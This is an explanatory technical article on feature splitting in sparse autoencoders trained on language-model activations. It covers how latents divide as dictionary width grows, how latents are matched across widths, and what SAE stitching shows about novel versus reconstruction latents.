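# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as the dictionary grows

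## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and the meaning of splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are learned units called latents, and researchers choose how many the SAE will have before training it. Feature splitting, which often occurs when that number is increased, is the replacement of one latent that was active on a broad class of inputs by several latents, each active on a narrower class. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named the phenomenon in 2023. People who build and use SAEs have since disagreed about whether it reveals finer structure inside the model or results from how SAEs are trained.

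### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method, mainly studies two models, whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 numbers in the channel that carries information from layer to layer.

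At some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but reading the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap makes activity along one direction look like faint activity along its neighbours, which does little harm as long as each property is rare. They demonstrated this in tiny artificial networks and were cautious about how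 far it carries over to real ones.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If superposition is right, the directions worth finding outnumber the entries of the vector, and a method for finding them has to allow for that. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has two steps:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

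Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows, one for each latent, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant vectors that training adjusts. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. What comes out, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is a list of $m$ numbers, and its $i$-th entry $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. The latent is active on an input when $f_i$ is above zero. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each latent, and this column is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in proportion to its activation. The reconstruction is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

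$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training looks for the matrices and constants that give the lowest average value, over billions of activation vectors, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The L1 norm, $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$, is the sum of the latents' activations, and the sparsity penalty is this sum multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes activations smaller or fewer but worsens the reconstruction.

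L0, a measure closely related to L1, is the number of latents active on an input. If three latents are active on a token, at 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, then L0 is 3 and L1 is 4.0. A code with one latent at 4.0 would have the same L1 but an L0 of 1. L0 is closer to what researchers care about, since a person reading the code has to look at each active latent in turn. But L0 changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so researchers use L1 instead. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve L1 without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at one.

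When there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same vector, and the sparsity penalty singles out a few of them. But as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model. The preference for few active latents comes from the researchers, who assume that any given input has only a few of the properties a model represents. Much of the argument over splitting is about what this preference does when there are many latents.

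Two design choices also bear on that argument. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger methods of finding sparse codes, partly because they worried that an iterative solver might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot read. A single matrix followed by a ReLU is about as powerful as a layer of the model. The reasoning is plausible, but researchers who took it up later left testing it as an open problem, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Bricken and colleagues also kept the encoder and decoder as separate matrices. They found that when latents have nearly the same decoder direction, their encoder rows differ more in direction. Such latents add almost the same vector to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs, as one would expect of latents that have split from a common parent.

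### Width and the main variants

Width, also called dictionary size, is the number of latents $m$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512, one latent for each neuron in the layer they studied, to 131,072. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,400 to about a million. Width does not measure how many things the model represents. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million are ever active.

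The effect of width is easiest to see when everything else is held fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same penalty weight and widths from 768 to 98,304. As width grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 rose from 35 to 44 over the first few doublings and then hardly changed. The widest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the narrowest but uses only slightly more of them to describe each vector, so its average latent is active on about one vector in 2,200, compared with one in 22 for the narrowest. This drop in frequency does not by itself show splitting, which occurs only when the extra latents divide up what the narrow dictionary already covered. They may instead represent rare things that it missed.

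In SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty, the penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct the vector best. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 without a penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch, so some inputs can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer. JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which its activation becomes zero, and includes L0 in the loss using an approximate gradient. All of these designs limit how many latents are active at once, but they leave training to determine how finely the latents divide up the inputs.

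### Latents and concepts

Early papers on SAEs use the word "feature" both for the units that an SAE learns and for whatever the model represents. Lieberum and colleagues kept the two apart by calling the learned units latents. A concept is a property of the input that the model may represent, such as being written in French. The distinction is useful because a latent is the SAE's approximation of a concept and can be a poor one.

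Concepts are harder to define than latents. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and leaned towards one without committing to it. Even with an agreed definition, a latent can fail to match a single feature. If two properties always occur together and in the same proportion, their directions add up to a single direction, and better reconstruction will not separate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the decoder columns only as candidate feature directions and warns against assuming that an SAE's dictionary is unique.

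A latent may also describe the text but give little information about the model. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with randomized weights. Claude 2, a language model, then wrote an explanation of each latent and predicted the latent's activations from it. Latents from the randomized network got a higher median score than latents from the trained one, largely because many of them were active on only one token and so were easy to explain. Human raters preferred the latents of the trained model. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. Being able to name a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the named concept.

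Better evidence comes from changing a latent's activation and observing the effects on the model's later layers and predictions. Bricken and colleagues asked that these effects agree with the interpretation suggested by the latent's inputs. This check is partly independent because SAE training doesn't use downstream effects. They still took no position on whether models are fundamentally made up of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

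### Feature splitting

Suppose a narrow SAE for one layer of a language model has a latent that is active on any word for a fruit. A wider SAE for the same layer instead has separate latents for citrus, berries and orchard fruit, which together are active on roughly the same words. The fruit latent is the parent latent, the three more specific ones are its child latents, and the replacement of the parent by its children is called feature splitting.

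The two SAEs are trained separately, so no latent literally divides. Saying that the citrus latent descends from the fruit latent is a judgement of similarity, which requires a stated measure. Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" for latents that come in clusters, such as those for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). They found one base64 latent, then three, then many more as they widened the dictionary.

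Some researchers include a cause in their definition of splitting. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as occurring when an SAE finds a sparse combination of existing directions that allows a smaller L0, and proposes extra loss terms to reduce it. By that definition, the citrus latent is a case of splitting only if its direction is a mixture of directions already in the dictionary, such as one for fruit and one for sourness. The plainer definition, in which a broad latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a wider SAE, is more useful here because it can be checked by comparing two dictionaries and does not assume why the change happened.

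The main dispute is whether splitting reflects the model or the SAE's training objective. Suppose a fruit latent splits into three child latents in a wider SAE. The model may well handle citrus and berries differently, if only because "zest" often follows "lemon" and seldom follows "blueberry", in which case the wider SAE has found a distinction the model makes. But the model might have a single direction for fruit and nothing finer, and the wider SAE might have used its extra latents for whatever reduced the loss. We would expect the same three child latents in either case.

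Bricken and colleagues favoured the view that splitting reflects structure in the model. They conjectured that there is an idealized set of features, many of them in tight clusters, which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a narrow dictionary returns a blurred summary of each cluster. Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of things they could already express instead of anything new, and they called it unclear whether this would make SAEs less useful. The 2026 paper *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, such as fruit with citrus beneath it, so splitting is not evidence that networks fail to encode them. If that is correct, a split alone reveals very little about the network, and showing that the distinction is real requires other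 evidence.

Someone who wants to detect or suppress everything the model does with fruit could use the parent latent in a smaller SAE, but would have to find every child latent in a wider one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* lists splitting among the limitations of SAEs for a related reason, because the broad category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour and may no longer have its own latent.

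It is also unclear whether any dictionary width is the right one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting should stop once the dictionary has room for the whole idealized set of features. They concluded that the correct number of latents matters less than one might think, since a narrower dictionary is still a fair summary. But in their own runs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, they kept finding new and rarer latents as they added more, with no sign of an end. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs of any size find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

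Knowing why features split would not be enough to choose a dictionary width. Even if every split matched a distinction the model really makes, splitting could continue for a very long time, for example from citrus to lemons to lemons in desserts. Someone studying how the model writes shopping lists would want a much smaller dictionary than someone studying how it writes about pastry.

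## What splitting looks like and how latents are matched across widths

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared latents across dictionaries of different widths, all trained on their one-layer transformer. They based their account of splitting mostly on three of these dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. Several of the cases they describe are messier than the fruit example.

### The base64 latents

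A base64 string looks like a random run of letters and digits, with an occasional plus sign or slash. The dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for such strings, and it seems to be active on all their tokens. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together seem to cover the tokens the single latent covered.

Two of the three were fairly easy to describe. One is active mainly on letters inside base64 strings and the other mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much less weight to tokens made of digits. Bricken and colleagues think the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, explains this difference. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". Another digit therefore can't follow a single-digit token, even in an otherwise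 random string, so a model that treats digits separately from letters can predict the next token a little better.

The third latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. This suggested that the latent might be active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, as opposed to an image or a compressed file. Four base64 characters encode three characters of text, so a string has to be decoded in groups of four, and starting partway through a group produces nonsense. For each of the examples on which the latents were most active, the researchers therefore found the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters in ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. The top examples for the third latent contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, and none of the top examples for the other two did. The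 comparison matters because searching for the most readable stretch tends to turn up something readable.

The three latents divide base64 by two different properties. Two of them distinguish letter tokens from digit tokens, and the third responds to whether the whole string encodes text. These categories overlap because a string that encodes text contains both letters and digits. The letter and digit latents also prefer their kind of token without being exclusive to it. Bricken and colleagues compared the letter latent with a formula that scores how much more probable a piece of text is as random base64 than as ordinary text, and found a correlation of only 0.38. They attribute the low correlation mostly to the formula, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings (made of digits and the letters A to F). The dictionary has a separate latent for those strings.

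### Technical prose, "the" and the letter P

Their other main example is technical writing. The narrowest dictionary has three latents for tokens in different technical settings, one of which is active mostly on "the" in mathematical prose. The wider dictionaries have latents for "the" in narrower fields, including machine learning, abstract algebra and topology, and the physics of gravitation and fields, and these latents predict correspondingly more specific words. Some latents in the wider dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since slightly different nouns follow the two articles.

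Splitting can be extensive. One of Bricken and colleagues' wider dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, which they had not expected. They noticed that narrow dictionaries tend to have latents for a context, such as DNA sequences, or for a token, while wide dictionaries tend to have latents for a particular token in a particular context. A latent for "the" in physics shares inputs with both a latent for "the" and a latent for physics, so it's unclear which should count as its parent.

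Splitting may also explain some latents in narrow dictionaries that looked like mistakes. Many of these are active on a single token, wherever it occurs. For example, one is active on the letter P wherever the tokenizer has cut a word such as "Pattern" into "P" and "attern". Such a latent is odd because the model could learn what usually follows "P" through a more direct route from input to output, without the layer under study. In a wider dictionary, the researchers found many latents for P, active in different contexts and with different effects on the next token. They concluded that the model had learned all of these and that the narrow dictionary had combined them.

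The explanation is convincing for the letter P, because they found the narrower latents. It is less convincing in general, because the SAE they trained on a network with randomized weights also had many single-token latents, and such a network has no learned distinctions for a narrow dictionary to merge. Some single-token latents may only reflect how often tokens occur.

### Splits in a large model

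Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that splitting also occurs in a model much larger than a one-layer transformer. They trained three SAEs, with widths of 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M), on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In one example, the 1M dictionary has a latent for San Francisco, while the wider dictionaries have several latents for narrower aspects of the city.

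Some of their other latents show how hard it can be to assign a parent. The 34M dictionary has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The 1M dictionary has one for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, and one for transit infrastructure, which is active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Templeton and colleagues present these as separate examples and don't claim that any descends from another. The bridge latent could plausibly descend from the tourist latent, the transit latent or the San Francisco latent, and its name isn't enough to determine which.

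Names are also unreliable because, as a later edition of the work, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), warns, many latents may represent something more specific than their examples reveal. The bridge latent at least passed a basic check. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, after any English in brackets was removed. So even with 34 million latents, the dictionary still had a general latent for the bridge that works across languages.

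These dictionaries also differ less in the number of latents they use than in width. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The widest dictionary is 32 times as large as the narrowest but has only about 11 times as many latents in use. The test could also count some very specific latents as dead, since one that is active on fewer than one token in 10 million will often not appear in the sample.

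### Measuring the similarity of two latents

Because names are unreliable, researchers compute a score for each pair of latents. The most direct approach is to run both SAEs on the same tokens and correlate the two latents' activations, which Bricken and colleagues call activation similarity. It works well when two latents are active on nearly the same tokens, but badly for a parent and a child. Suppose a parent is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens out of a million, and a child is active at strength 1 on four of those 100. The correlation is about 0.2, even though the parent is active every time the child is.

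For their family graphs Bricken and colleagues therefore used a masked cosine similarity. Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the activations of the two latents on token $t$, and $T_a$ and $T_b$ for the sets of tokens on which each is active. Over any set of tokens $T$, the cosine similarity is

$$c_T = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in T} a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t\in T} b_t^2}}$$

and the masked cosine similarity is the larger of $c_{T_a}$ and $c_{T_b}$. On the parent's 100 tokens, the example gives $4/(10\times 2)=0.2$. On the child's four tokens it gives $4/(2\times 2)=1$, so the score for the pair is 1. In effect, the measure asks whether either latent's tokens lie inside the other's, which is what we want to know about a possible split.

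However, a high score doesn't always mean that two latents belong to the same family. A latent that is active at a steady strength on almost every token will score close to 1 with any latent whose own activations don't vary much, so it would appear in the graph as the parent of a large part of the dictionary. This could easily happen, since Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of latents that are active extremely often, and it remained as their SAEs grew wider. It would be sensible to remove such latents before drawing families. Bricken and colleagues removed latents at the other extreme, those active on fewer than one in a million tokens, because hardly any could be interpreted. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had 292 of these and another 168 that were dead.

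A cheaper method ignores the text altogether and compares decoder directions. Its score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure to trace latents across three widths. Two latents with a high score can still be active on different inputs. The three base64 latents, for example, have similar decoder directions but mostly respond to different tokens.

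The number of children also affects this score. Suppose that a parent's direction is the average of the directions of $k$ children, and that every pair of children has cosine similarity $\rho$. The cosine between the parent and any one child is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, this comes to about 0.68 for three children and about 0.52 for eleven. A researcher who only counted pairs above 0.6 would see the three-way split but miss the eleven-way split, even though the children are equally similar to one another in both cases. The parent would seem to have been replaced by eleven unrelated latents.

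Latents can also be compared by their logit weights, which are the amounts by which each latent raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. This comparison can disagree sharply with the other measures. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, from SAEs trained on two separate one-layer transformers, whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose logit weights were negatively correlated. Both are active on abbreviations for the PLOS journals in citations, and both predict the full stop that comes next. Neither has a large effect on any other token, but the remaining weights, which are small and close to random, are so numerous that they determine the correlation. The researchers got much better agreement when they multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next, which leaves out most of the irrelevant weights.

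### Drawing a family graph

To group latents into families, a researcher draws a graph that links a latent in the narrow dictionary to any latent in the wide one when their score is above a chosen threshold. This graph is called bipartite because it has two sides and links only between them. A latent family is a connected group, meaning all the latents that can be reached from one another by following links. With three or more dictionaries, the researcher links latents between each pair of neighbouring widths in the same way.

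Bricken and colleagues drew a line between two latents when their masked cosine similarity was above about 0.4. They chose that threshold to keep the graph small enough to look at while still showing some of the variety of splitting. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it gives no reason to think that pairs scoring 0.41 are related and pairs scoring 0.39 are not.

A small invented case shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for fruit and a latent for baking, and a wider one has latents for citrus, berries, pie fillings, bread and olives. The masked cosine similarities are:

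| Latent in the wide dictionary | Similarity to "fruit" | Similarity to "baking" |
|---|---|---|
| Citrus | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Berries | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Pie fillings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Olives | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Bread | 0.05 | 0.77 |

These ten scores give a different picture at each of four thresholds:

| Threshold | Children of "fruit" | Children of "baking" | Wide latents with no parent | Connected groups with a parent |
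|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | none | 1 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 2 | olives | 1 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1 | olives | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | berries, pie fillings, olives | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.40, fruit and baking belong to one family because the pie fillings latent has a line to each. Raising the threshold to 0.45 removes one of those lines and leaves two separate trees, in which fruit has split into three latents and baking has narrowed to bread. At 0.70 there is no splitting, because each narrow latent has one counterpart and the other three wide latents look like new discoveries. A researcher could truthfully report any of these results. Connected groups are especially sensitive to the threshold because one weak line is enough to join two large families, and in a graph of many thousands of latents, a chain of weak lines can join latents that have nothing in common. It would help to draw the graph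 at several thresholds and report which lines persist. In the invented case, the lines between fruit and citrus and between baking and bread survive at every threshold.

Some researchers avoid thresholds by linking each wide latent to its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary. In the example, this links citrus, berries, pie fillings and olives to fruit, and bread to baking. The rule always produces trees, because every wide latent gets exactly one parent. It also can't identify new latents, because even a latent unlike anything in the narrow dictionary has a nearest neighbour.

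### Latents that merge

Bricken and colleagues found that their graph for technical prose was more complex than a tree, because latents at one width both split and merged to form the latents at the next. The pie fillings in the invented case are an example of a merge. Another is a latent for "the" in physics, if the narrow dictionary has one latent for "the" and another for physics.

Merges are to be expected, because a tree requires each latent in the wide dictionary to fall within a single latent of the narrow one, and nothing in training enforces this. Each SAE is trained from scratch to minimize loss with the latents it has. With few latents, the best arrangement might group words by token and ignore topic, while with many it might group some words by topic first, creating groups that cut across the old ones.

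O'Neill and colleagues studied feature splitting in SAEs trained on text embeddings from an OpenAI model. Each embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole text, in this case the abstract of a scientific paper, so the latents are active on abstracts rather than tokens. They used about 272,000 abstracts from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science, and focused on three TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents (16 active at a time), 6,144 latents (32 active) and 9,216 latents (64 active). They matched each latent in a larger SAE to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one by decoder direction.

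If splitting were a clean tree, going from the narrowest dictionary to the widest directly or through the middle one should lead to the same latents. For each narrow latent, they collected the widest dictionary's latents by both routes and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Some sets matched perfectly, but nearly all of these had three or fewer members, and many belonged to latents that hardly changed between the dictionaries. For the rest, the overlap was mostly between 0 and 0.6. So although the matching rule guarantees a tree between any two dictionaries, the trees are not consistent across all three.

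A latent for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, recurred in all three SAEs with cosine similarities above 0.98 and did not split. A latent for periodicity in astronomical data also recurred in all three, but the larger SAEs had narrower latents around it. One of these, for regular flickering in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointed at Earth), appeared only in the largest SAE. The narrower latents did not replace the broad one, although O'Neill and colleagues treat this as a standard case of splitting.

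The match can also be an accident. All three SAEs have a latent for luminous blue variables (LBV), a rare kind of star. In the largest SAE, two more latents have it as their nearest neighbour. One is for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models, which describe a universe with unevenly distributed matter, and the other is for Lyman-break galaxies (LBG). These are not particularly related to the star or to each other. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the similar abbreviations caused the grouping, and they treat the two latents as new. A nearest-neighbour rule with no check on the score would have counted this as one latent splitting into three.

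### Families inside one dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues also describe feature families, which differ from the latent families above. A feature family lies within a single SAE and consists of one broad latent and several narrower ones that tend to be active on the same abstracts. Such families can exist because an SAE can have a latent for a general topic alongside latents for its parts, as with periodicity.

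To find the families, they started with latents that a language model could label well enough to predict their activations. For each pair $i$ and $j$, they divided the number of abstracts on which both are active by the number on which $i$ is active, and they dropped links where this share was below 0.1. From the remaining links they kept a maximum spanning tree, the set of strongest links that connects the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequently active latent to the less frequent one. A family consists of a top latent, which has no incoming links, and every latent that can be reached from it. They then removed the top latents and repeated the process, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside and across the first ones.

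A spanning tree has no loops by definition, so the tree shape of each family is no evidence that its latents form a hierarchy. How often latents are active together is better evidence, because in a real hierarchy each child should often be active with its parent and seldom with its siblings. For the smallest astrophysics SAE, children were typically active with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another. For the largest computer science SAE the ratio was only 1.2, so its families were barely hierarchical. Families typically had five to seven members, and depending on the SAE, between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately as a whole. O'Neill and colleagues say that the low-scoring families appear to be mostly spurious.

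The method finds some hierarchies, more clearly in astrophysics than in computer science, but leaves most latents outside them. It never compares two widths, so it provides little direct evidence about splitting, but it is a useful check on a cross-width graph. If a broad latent seems to have split, we can look for a latent in the wide dictionary that still covers the whole topic. If there is one, the wide dictionary has added detail and kept the general category.

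### What else changes along with width

Ideally, two dictionaries being compared would differ only in width. This is hard to arrange, and the biggest complication is L0, the number of latents active on each input. O'Neill and colleagues doubled L0 each time they moved to a larger SAE. When they varied width and L0 separately, raising L0 made the latents of different SAEs less alike even at a fixed width. With an L0 of 16, more than 1,100 latents recurred at all three widths with a cosine above 0.95, and that number fell sharply as L0 rose. Some of the difference between their three main SAEs is therefore due to L0, but we can't determine how much from the family trees.

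Fixing the penalty weight instead of L0 doesn't fully solve the problem, because L0 still rose with width in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries of Leask and colleagues. The same problem arises when researchers combine latents from SAEs of several widths into one dictionary, as in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, because the combined dictionary tends to have a higher L0 than the SAEs it is compared with.

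Lieberum and colleagues included series of SAEs in Gemma Scope to allow cleaner comparisons across widths. Each series has six widths, doubling from $2^{14}$ (16,384) to $2^{19}$ (524,288). One is for layer 12 of the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters, and the other is for layer 20 of the model with about 9 billion. All the SAEs in a series take their activations from the same place in the model and use the same set of penalty weights. For one of those weights, the SAEs for the larger model all have an L0 of about 50. As in GPT-2 Small, the typical latent is active on fewer tokens as width grows, apart from the very frequent latents mentioned above. Lieberum and colleagues released the series so that others could study how latents relate across widths, and did not match the latents in their own work.

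Even this series isn't perfectly controlled, because the narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the other five widths on 8 billion. The difference could matter for rare latents, which need a lot of text to be learned well. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs with about a million latents at the same layers, but Lieberum and colleagues leave them out of the series because they were trained with a different range of penalty weights. Those SAEs were also trained on more text, 16 billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues likewise chose the training length of their 34M dictionary separately, to get the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget, so it may differ from their other dictionaries in more than width.

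Even when two SAEs have the same width, many latents in one may have only an approximate counterpart in the other if training started from different random seeds. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with different random seeds, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each, using the same settings. For each latent in one SAE, they looked for the most similar latent in the other. The median activation correlation was 0.72, well above the 0.46 for the closest neurons but well short of 1. They suggest that some latents may match poorly because the two dictionaries split the same features differently.

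That experiment changed the transformer as well as the SAE, so it probably exaggerates how much two SAEs trained on the same model would differ. A more direct test would be to train two SAEs of the same width on the same activations with different seeds, draw the family graph between them with the usual measure and threshold, and count the splits and merges. If there were about as many as between a narrow and a wide dictionary, there would be little reason to attribute the splits and merges between the narrow and wide dictionaries to width.

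## Whether a wider dictionary adds information or only detail

Leask and colleagues compared their GPT-2 Small SAEs with others of the same width and of different widths. They counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match. Between the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, only 57% of the wider SAE's latents did, which left 657 unmatched. The extra width therefore caused far more change than retraining alone. Some of the unmatched latents may represent things that the narrow SAE missed. Others may be children of latents it already had, with directions too far from the parent's to count as a match.

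### Moving latents between dictionaries

To tell these possibilities apart, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which combines latents from two trained SAEs into one hybrid dictionary and measures how well the hybrid reconstructs the model's activations. If $A$ is the set of latents taken from the narrow SAE and $B$ the set taken from the wide one, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{b}^{N} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{b}^{W} + \sum_{i\in A} f^{N}_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}^{N}_i + \sum_{j\in B} f^{W}_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}^{W}_j, \qquad \alpha=\frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

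$N$ and $W$ denote the narrow and wide SAEs, and $\alpha$ weights their constant vectors by the number of latents each SAE contributes. The weighting hardly matters in practice because the constant vectors are nearly identical. Each latent keeps its own encoder row and decoder direction. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activation vectors, so their latents can be combined directly.

The simplest test is to add one latent from the wide SAE to the narrow SAE and see whether the average squared error rises or falls. Suppose an activation vector has 4 units along some direction, and the wide SAE has a latent that adds 3.8 units along it. If the narrow SAE reconstructs none of this, adding the latent cuts the squared error along that direction from 16 to 0.04. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs 3.5 units, the combined reconstruction counts the same thing twice, and the error rises from 0.25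 to 10.89. If the narrow SAE reconstructs 1.5 units, the combined reconstruction overshoots, but the error still falls from 6.25 to 1.69.

More generally, let $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be what the narrow SAE fails to reconstruct. Ignoring the tiny change in the constant vector, inserting latent $j$ changes the average squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_j^2 - 2f_j\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\big]$$

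The error therefore falls if the narrow SAE is typically missing more than half of what the latent would add on the inputs where the latent is active. This can happen even if the narrow SAE already captures part of the concept.

A latent that raises the error when inserted can still replace existing latents. Leask and colleagues build a family graph from decoder cosine similarities and swap whole connected groups. In the earlier fruit and baking example, with a threshold of 0.40, they would remove the fruit and baking latents together and insert those for citrus, berries, pie fillings and bread. They would add the olives latent without removing anything, because it has no link.

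### Novel and reconstruction latents

Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort them by cosine alone. A latent in the wide SAE is a reconstruction latent if its cosine with any decoder direction in the narrow SAE is above a threshold, and a novel latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, based on where insertions switched from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it.

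*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, their first write-up, gives the results of inserting each of the 1,536 latents, one at a time, into the SAE with 768:

| | Novel (cosine 0.7 or less) | Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

The cosine threshold correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for 80% of the latents, but always guessing that it falls would be right for 59%. The prediction is more reliable when the cosine is low, since 96% of the novel latents lower the error, while 32% of the reconstruction latents also lower it. If we defined novelty by the effect on the error, there would be 909 novel latents instead of 657.

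The write-up calls its cosine threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case gives almost the same number. Suppose an input is $a$ units along a child's direction, and the narrow SAE has only a parent latent, whose direction has cosine $s$ with the child's. The parent's best reconstruction is $as$ units along its own direction. Inserting the child at strength $a$ then changes the squared error by $a^2(2s^2-1)$, so it reduces the error only when $s$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

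In this case the parent is active on exactly the right inputs, and the child still counts as novel if its direction is far enough away. This could easily happen with real latents. In the discussion below the write-up, the researchers reported that the 768-wide SAE has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-wide SAE has latents for individual days. They also reported that the weekday direction seems close to the average of the day directions. If it were exactly the average, then by the earlier formula for a parent and its children, the days would need a cosine of at least 0.41 with each other to count as reconstruction latents. Below that, the method would count all seven as novel, although the narrow dictionary already had a latent for weekdays.

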